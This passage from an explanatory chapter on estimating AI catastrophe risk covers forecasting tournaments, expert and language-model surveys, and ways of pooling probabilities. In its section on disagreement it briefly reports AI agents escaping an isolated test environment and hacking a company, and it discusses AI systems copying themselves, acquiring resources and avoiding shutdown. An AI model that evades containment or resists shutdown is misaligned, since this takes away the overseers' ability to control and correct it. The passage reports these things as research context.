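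A probability can also be higher because it refers to a milder event. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. These probabilities are higher than a 5% chance of extinction with no time limit, but they cover much milder outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The money threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth step, and a million deaths is about 1/800 of the toll of a global catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

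A modeller should not combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the list includes overlapping entries such as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Doing so, with each risk at exactly 10%, would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one such catastrophe in five years. The design is still much more useful to policymakers than the researcher surveys, because the experts answered a second time on the assumption that people take pragmatic measures against the risks. The number of risks above 10% then fell from 18 to five.

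### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent spends perhaps a minute on a question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know what people would say after months of work, with money at stake and opponents' arguments to answer. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, whose good record comes from questions that resolve within about two years.

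Participants first made their own forecasts and then worked in teams, where they exchanged reasons and criticism in writing and could revise their forecasts. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The table gives the median long-run answers. In its two lower rows, the experts are specialists in the relevant field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes.

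| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two for catastrophe and six for extinction. This suggests that they disagreed less about whether a catastrophe will happen than about whether humanity would survive it. The same pattern appeared in Carlsmith's six steps, where the superforecasters' low overall estimate came mostly from the last three.

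Experts and forecasters disagree even about which dangers are more likely. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by nuclear war was about seven times their median for engineered pathogens. Ord, by contrast, estimates that engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that is unlikely to explain a reversal of this size. The disagreement therefore remains even if such credences are read only as a ranking, as Stern advises.

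Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction is impossible, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting it. Checking the forecasts in 2100 would not help much either. If humanity is still alive then, the superforecasters' 1% risk will have implied a 99% chance of survival, and the experts' 6% a 94% chance. Survival would therefore be very weak evidence for the lower figure, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1.

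The institute therefore rewarded things it could observe sooner. It paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted the other participants' forecasts well. It calls this forecasting skill intersubjective accuracy. The hope is that people who can predict what many informed people will say also judge distant events well. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. But scores on this measure depend on knowing what the others believe, so they would not reveal an error that most participants share.

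Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Several participants gave reasons in the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and he often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said that, as far as he knew, an online comment thread had never changed his beliefs, and that he had kept wishing for a call. A third suspected that splitting people into camps of experts and superforecasters had made both more stubborn.

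The experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusual. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 6% therefore can't be taken as the view of nuclear, biological and AI specialists at large.

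People in the tournament who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. These are separate technical subjects, so the forecasts probably reflected partly a general sense of how fragile the world is. If a modeller takes several inputs from the same person, the errors are likely to be in the same direction and will not cancel out.

### Checking the forecasters' record

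By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

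The overall tie hides opposite errors. Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
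| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts expect fast progress in their own field, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

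Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. This makes the tournament harder to use as evidence about catastrophes, because an assumption of no change scores well every year until a catastrophe happens. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

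The institute sorted the participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100, hoping to learn whose long-run estimates to trust. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the short-run record gives a modeller no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, or the reverse.

The superforecasters were the more surprised by AI's progress, but how much this should raise their estimate of the risk from AI depends on why that estimate was low. Forecasters who thought that powerful AI would not arrive this century should now raise their estimate a good deal. Those who already expected it by 2070, but thought that people would survive it, have learned much less from an early gold medal.

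Superforecasters are no longer reliably more cautious than experts. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular AI panel for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel also forecast when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* are 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Neither question is about extinction, so superforecasters may still expect AI to advance quickly and do serious harm without ending humanity.

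The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Why informed people still disagree

The tournament may have failed to bring participants' views closer because they barely engaged with one another. If so, a smaller and more intensive project should do better. The institute ran one with 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

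Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Their views had hardly changed by the end, although Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments. He concludes that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement, but acknowledges that someone could always ask for more time, such as 1,000 hours.

The second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The institute looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and asked everyone how far each possible answer would move them. One crux was whether two major powers would formally declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030. Such a war would worry the concerned group more, probably because it would speed up investment in AI. The crux that mattered most to them was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body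 would conclude that the best systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

The sceptics gave that conclusion only about a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If their probabilities are consistent, the estimates they would hold after each answer must average to the one they hold now. Let x be their estimate if METR reaches no such conclusion:

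0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x

This gives x = 0.091%. The sceptics are therefore 99% sure that the answer will barely change their estimate, so the question is unlikely to settle the dispute. Even the best short-term question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

The sceptics' 1% already looks low. Smartmania reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July 2026 had first escaped from an isolated test environment. Such an escape falls well short of surviving a determined attempt to switch a system off, but it makes such a finding by 2030 easier to imagine.

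Karger found more support for two other explanations, that the groups disagree about the longer run and that they disagree about the world in general, such as how well governments respond to danger. The groups gave similar chances that AI will exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

The two groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period. For the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction by AI and cases in which AI causes the population to fall by half or more and wellbeing to drop sharply. If the risk were constant, 30% over 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.7^(1/10), or 3.5%, per century, which is 35 times the sceptics' 0.1% for extinction by 2100. The sceptics must therefore think that this century is much safer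 than later ones, that most of the bad outcomes stop short of extinction, or both. A modeller who asked only about extinction by 2100 would have recorded a 250-fold disagreement and missed that both groups think AI could go very badly wrong.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) proposes a simpler reason, that many AI experts do not know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their knowledge of several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

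The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and tends to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. The other sees future AI as an agent that may resist control. The first group was less familiar with safety research. For example, 41% of the people who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 15% of those who knew more about it.

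Field's data only weakly support his suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² = 0.053). The group that knew about scalable oversight had only about 26 people, so 15% of it is about four. The sample also included roughly ten safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work and probably chose that work because they were worried.

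He also ran a more direct test, in which each participant read one of four texts, three of which warned about future technology, and then rated the statements again. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short text gives people little information, but together with Karger's 50 to 100 hours, this result gives little reason to expect that explaining the arguments would bring the estimates together.

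### Percentages and odds

In a survey run alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried two ways of asking educated members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percent gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower.

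Asking for percentages may push people towards answers between 1 and 99. The smallest whole percentage above zero, 1%, is already 300,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections, and long odds used for lotteries. A person who only wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" may therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds.

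However, the second group saw different examples as well as a different format, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One suggested showing some people unlikely events in percent, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of death by lightning, and others likely events in odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. A full test would need four groups, one for each combination of format and examples.

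It is also unclear how far the effect extends to specialists. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be smaller for the experts, most of whom had already thought their views through, and for superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still change the result a thousandfold. Grace and colleagues point out that the AI researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher numbers, which makes their estimates less likely to fall to one in millions. But nobody in their survey answered in odds. Karger says that forecasters do not yet know how to elicit very low probabilities.

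Neither of the public's median estimates is fit to use as a model input, because the experiment shows that most people had no stable number in mind before being asked. The same caution applies to opinion polls on extinction.

### Asking language models

Language models are much cheaper to survey than people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first of Grace and colleagues' three questions, word for word. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, and also asked for a 90% interval, a main cause and a short explanation.

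The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. A small part of this difference arises because each model's five answers were averaged, while each researcher answered once. Repeated answers from the same model varied far too little for averaging to explain the rest.

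The models' estimates are not independent. Developers train the models on much the same text, including the surveys and expert estimates that the question is about, and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. Ord's 1 in 10 and the 10% median for the question about losing control were both published long before the models answered. In 18% of the explanations, the model mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Treating the models as 241 independent experts would give their mean a standard error of 4.6/√241, or 0.3 percentage points, which would make the risk from AI seem much more certain than it is.

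A standard formula shows how quickly such overlap destroys the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two of n respondents have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent respondents. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten. With 0.5, they are worth two. The narrow spread does not reveal the size of ρ, because an error that all the models share moves every answer together and leaves the spread unchanged. Nor does a wider spread among humans make their average worse. It may only mean that more of them did their own thinking.

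Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as copying. The typical estimate rose from about 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the interval. Kauk considers whether capable models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities and concludes that the data do not show this. Models released after early March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older ones, but this could equally be because they share more training data. A better test would be to train a model without the published estimates and ask it the same question.

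For the same reason, the five simulated experts in the cybercrime study, all played by one language model, count as one source.

### Designing an elicitation

Whom to ask depends on the step. AI researchers can judge whether a system with certain abilities is feasible by 2035, but they have no special knowledge of whether a society that has lost its power grids can recover. People who study disasters, infrastructure and war are better placed to judge that. Superforecasters are a useful second panel for every step, mainly because their errors are likely to differ from specialists' errors. The modeller should invite people from a list that somebody else could reconstruct, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and report how many were on it, how many replied and how many dropped out.

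A usable question specifies the event, the period and the conditions in one sentence, such as "What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050, at least 10% of the people then alive die within five years because of AI systems, given the laws and safety measures you expect?" The same respondents should then estimate the probability of extinction over the same period, which cannot be higher than their first answer, and of the original event by 2100, which cannot be lower. Respondents who break either rule have misread a question or have no settled view, and should have a chance to revise their answers before anyone uses them.

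Everyone should answer alone and write down reasons before any discussion. Otherwise, the later answers may only repeat the first confident one.

Some biases have a direction that the modeller can expect in advance, although their size varies.

| Design choice | Likely effect on the estimate | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting at an event or through contacts | Higher | Draw names at random from a fixed list |
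| Naming one route to catastrophe | Higher | Leave the route out for a random half |
| Dividing 100% among several outcomes | Lower for the worst outcome | Also ask about the worst outcome by itself |
| Answers in percent only | Probably higher for very rare events | Display each answer as "1 in X" too, and let people change it |
| Examples of very rare events | Probably lower | Give different people different examples |
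| Forecasting a fast-moving technology | Too slow, judging by AI since 2022 | Add questions that resolve within a year, and report the scores |

The last safeguard tests whether a panel understands the technology, which is useful for the early steps of a model, but the tournament's results suggest it will not identify whose estimate of extinction is right. Where two reasonable wordings give different answers, the modeller should run the model with both. If the wording changes which policy looks better, adding respondents will not fix the problem, because a larger sample only makes the estimate from each wording more precise.

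## Combining estimates and carrying uncertainty through

After an elicitation, a modeller has a range of answers for each input and must combine them into one result. Multiplying the average answers for each step is quick, but the product doesn't show how much higher or lower the risk could be. The type of average used can also change the result severalfold.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the modeller thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If learning one step's probability would reveal nothing about the others, the eight possible combinations are equally likely.

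| Steps with a 90% probability | Share of cases | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. But in half the cases the risk is 0.9% or less, and nearly three quarters of the mean comes from the one case in eight where all three steps are likely.

The mean is the probability the modeller should give to the catastrophe. About 125 of 1,000 worlds that fit this description would suffer it. The median, which has half the cases on either side, describes a typical case and lies between 0.9% and 8.1%. A reader who sees only the median will underestimate the chance of disaster, while the mean alone doesn't show that most of that chance comes from an unlikely case.

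Real inputs can take any value in a range, so nobody can list every combination. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a value for each input at random, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. With 10,000 runs of the three-step example, the simulated mean would usually be within half a percentage point of 12.5%. More runs would bring it closer, but the risks would still range from 0.1% to 72.9%, because that spread comes from uncertainty about the inputs.

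The simulation also has to reflect any links between the inputs. If one hidden fact determines all three, as in the earlier example of a careless and a careful world, only the top and bottom rows of the table can occur, and the mean is 36.5%. That is nearly three times the 12.5% mean for independent steps, although the modeller's estimate for each step has not changed. Someone who thinks the steps are as likely as not to share a cause should use 24.5%, halfway between the two means.

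The simplest way to simulate a shared cause is to draw its value first and then draw each input from a range that fits that value. Murray and colleagues did something similar in their cybercrime models by using a single expert's answers throughout each run.

### Froolow's low-risk worlds

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Froolow, combines different people's answers within each run of its model and reaches a much lower figure for AI risk than most of the people he surveyed gave. He wrote it for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to test its own estimates. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and would have treated a fall to 3% as a major change.

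Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them considered themselves experts to some degree. He based his questions on Carlsmith's steps but took the invention of AGI as given, set no deadline, and excluded catastrophes that someone deliberately orders an AI system to cause. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

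Froolow took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when reasonable estimates suggest there should be many. He quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

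To apply this to AI, Froolow picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the resulting risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Many of the risks were low because one low answer can make the product small, and high answers cannot offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

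His headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a 25% probability has odds of 0.25/0.75, or one third. To average n probabilities this way, one converts them to odds, takes the nth root of their product, and converts the answer back to a probability with p = odds/(1 + odds).

The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. Finding it does not require a simulation, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means. The 18.7% is higher because Froolow took the geometric mean of odds of the answers to each step and then multiplied. For the 1.6%, he multiplied first and then took the geometric mean of odds. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing when he took this average, and the uncertainty in the inputs did not lower the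 mean risk.

Readers of the essay also objected to mixing the experts' answers, because this assumes that people who are optimistic about one step are no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. Suppose one expert gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers, the mean is only 2.6% and the median 0.1%, because most runs combine the optimist's answers on some steps with the pessimist's on others, a set of beliefs that neither expert holds.

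Froolow accepted that this was the strongest argument against his method. He replied that the answers in his survey were only modestly correlated, and that merging overlapping steps had little effect on his headline estimate. A reader then proposed a better test, multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the results. This gave a mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.7% when answers were mixed across respondents, and a geometric mean of 2.3% instead of 1.6%. Froolow thought an error of that size was tolerable when opinions differ by orders of magnitude, but correcting it nearly doubles the mean and moves it above the Future Fund's 15%.

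Other readers questioned the use of the geometric mean for decisions. Suppose a bet wins $80 or loses $20, and the probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall probability of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and someone who relied on it would turn down a good bet. The comparison with aliens fails for the same reason. The mean number of civilisations does not give the chance that there are none, but the simulated values in the AI model are already probabilities, so their mean is the probability of catastrophe.

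Froolow answered that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that his main point was about the distribution. He compared AI risk to buying a house in an area where the average risk of fire is 10% a year. If one bad electrician wired some of the houses, the buyer's actual risk might be 50% or 1%. It would be sensible to rewire or sell at 50% and to do very little at 1%, so the buyer should find out who did the wiring before acting on the average.

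This is good advice if such a fact exists and the buyer can discover it. A survey that collects one number per person does not show that such a fact exists. A respondent who answers 50% might think the outcome depends on luck, or might be unsure whether the risk is 1% or 99%. Froolow's simulation treats both cases the same way. The 51% is therefore the share of combinations of different respondents' answers that multiply to less than 3%, which is a much weaker claim than a 51% probability that the world is safe. Froolow also agreed that his analysis assumed Carlsmith's chain of steps and that a model with several routes to catastrophe needed separate work.

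### Pooling two opinions

The choice of average matters just as much with only two numbers. Take the 0.1% and 25% that the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned groups gave for extinction caused by AI. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%. The geometric mean of odds is

√(0.001/0.999 × 0.25/0.75) = 0.0183,

which converts to a probability of 1.8%. The same two opinions produce pooled estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

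The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two figures is right and each is equally likely to be. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this using two experts who give 1% and 10%, and a reader who has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. More extreme numbers make the argument clearer. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million. That figure makes the bridge look safe, although nobody who takes the first engineer seriously should drive across it.

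The weights can be unequal. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics 90%, should put the risk at 2.6%, which is still 26 times the sceptics' figure.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to how confident the sceptics are. If they lowered their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 12.6% to 12.5%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%. This sensitivity also makes the geometric mean vulnerable to careless answers near zero. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled probability zero, whatever everyone else answered. Froolow had to change answers of 0% to 1%, and 100% to 99%, before he could convert them to odds.

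In two large comparisons of forecasts, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody can make the same comparison for forecasts of extinction.

The geometric mean of odds also has a property called external Bayesianity, which means that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose everyone learns something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Each group's odds rise tenfold, and so do the pooled odds, to a probability of 15.4%. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 58.9%, while updating first gives 39.0%.

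The discrepancy comes from keeping the weights equal, not from a flaw in the arithmetic mean. The concerned group thought the new evidence much more likely than the sceptics did, so its weight should rise from 50% to about 76% once the evidence appears. With that weight, the second calculation also gives 58.9%. A geometric mean with fixed weights does not account for which group predicted the evidence better.

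The geometric mean is therefore a reasonable default when forecasters have broadly similar worldviews and their numbers differ partly through noise. The arithmetic mean is better when the numbers come from incompatible models. The sceptics and the concerned group seem to disagree about how the world works, which makes the arithmetic mean (12.6%) easier to defend than the geometric mean (1.8%). But an average of two opposed groups doesn't represent either group's view, so a modeller should also publish their separate estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

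### When the argument itself may be wrong

Pooling cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report on a possible catastrophe gives the probability that it will happen if the report's argument is sound. Readers want to know the probability overall. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

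P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe is still unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

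The total depends as much on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed as on the chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this chance is usually the harder of the two to estimate.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors.

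They also split the question into three parts. The theory is the general science, such as the law of gravity. The model applies it to a particular case, for instance by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation produces the number. Since an arithmetical slip does not depend on whether the theory and model are good enough,

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct).

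Values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% give the argument a 98.8% chance of being sound and a 1.2% chance of being flawed. Even the last factor deserves attention. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on getting it right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

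Extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. The formula also pulls very high estimates down. If an argument for a 99.9% chance of doom has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 50% if it were, the overall figure is 94.9%.

Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments for a conclusion are flawed. This is their reply to the objection that no amount of research could reassure anyone, because every argument might be flawed. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same theory provide less reassurance, because one mistake could defeat both.

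The formula became part of a debate about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the collider's safety assessment was wrong, and says this chance makes up most of the upper bound on the risk. The risk can be far below that bound, because the collider could be safe even if the assessment was wrong. If the chance of an error is 1 in 100 and the chance of disaster given an error is 1 in a million, the risk is 1 in 100 million.

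The correction has a smaller effect on most AI estimates because they are higher, and it can raise or lower them. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's original 5% but thinks there is a 30% chance that his argument is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 3.8%. If it is 20%, because he missed other routes to catastrophe, the total rises to 9.5%. The correction matters more for smaller estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. A 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, with a 10% risk if it is, would raise that to 1.3%.

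### Belief and Plausibility

All these methods produce a single probability, which looks the same whether it is based on abundant evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, to report the strength of the evidence separately.

He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Only one side is certain to have a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show one is 1/6. Four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you guess from the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

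Lohn writes this as a triplet of evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance, which add up to one. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. He calculates probability as

evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against).

The same probability can therefore come from very different states of knowledge. The concerned group's 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], if its members think they know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if they have almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. The sceptics could even have the same Belief in catastrophe as the concerned group. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, and they would disagree only about how strong the evidence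 against catastrophe is. Nobody asked the real groups for this information, so we don't know whether this describes them.

Lohn shows how to combine estimates using two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's.

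Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other entries by 0.71 so that they add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. If the remaining 85% and 80% are counted as ignorance instead of evidence against, there is no conflict and the two rules agree. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30% reliable, multiplying the evidence for and against by 0.3 and counting the rest as ignorance.

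| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because it treats them as independent evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so the rule would count much of their evidence twice. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which extends the geometric mean of odds to triplets. With experts who are 30% reliable, it gives a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75%.

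Lohn concedes that no rule is always best, and that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results. The inputs are still guesses about something nobody can measure. Experts have had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility, so their Belief and Plausibility figures could be less accurate. He also expects that high ignorance could produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy.

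Another problem is that his formula gives a probability of 100% whenever an expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against, as in [0.15, 0, 0.85], however great the expert's ignorance. A policymaker weighing the cost of a safety measure against the risk would also struggle to use a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, because neither is the chance that the catastrophe will happen.

The more useful part of Lohn's proposal is that policymakers who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The expert can answer in words, and the answers would help show whether a low estimate comes from good evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger.

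### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input does. In a model that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, raising any input by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so changing each input by the same percentage can't show which ones matter most. A better test varies each input across the range of values that informed people give it.

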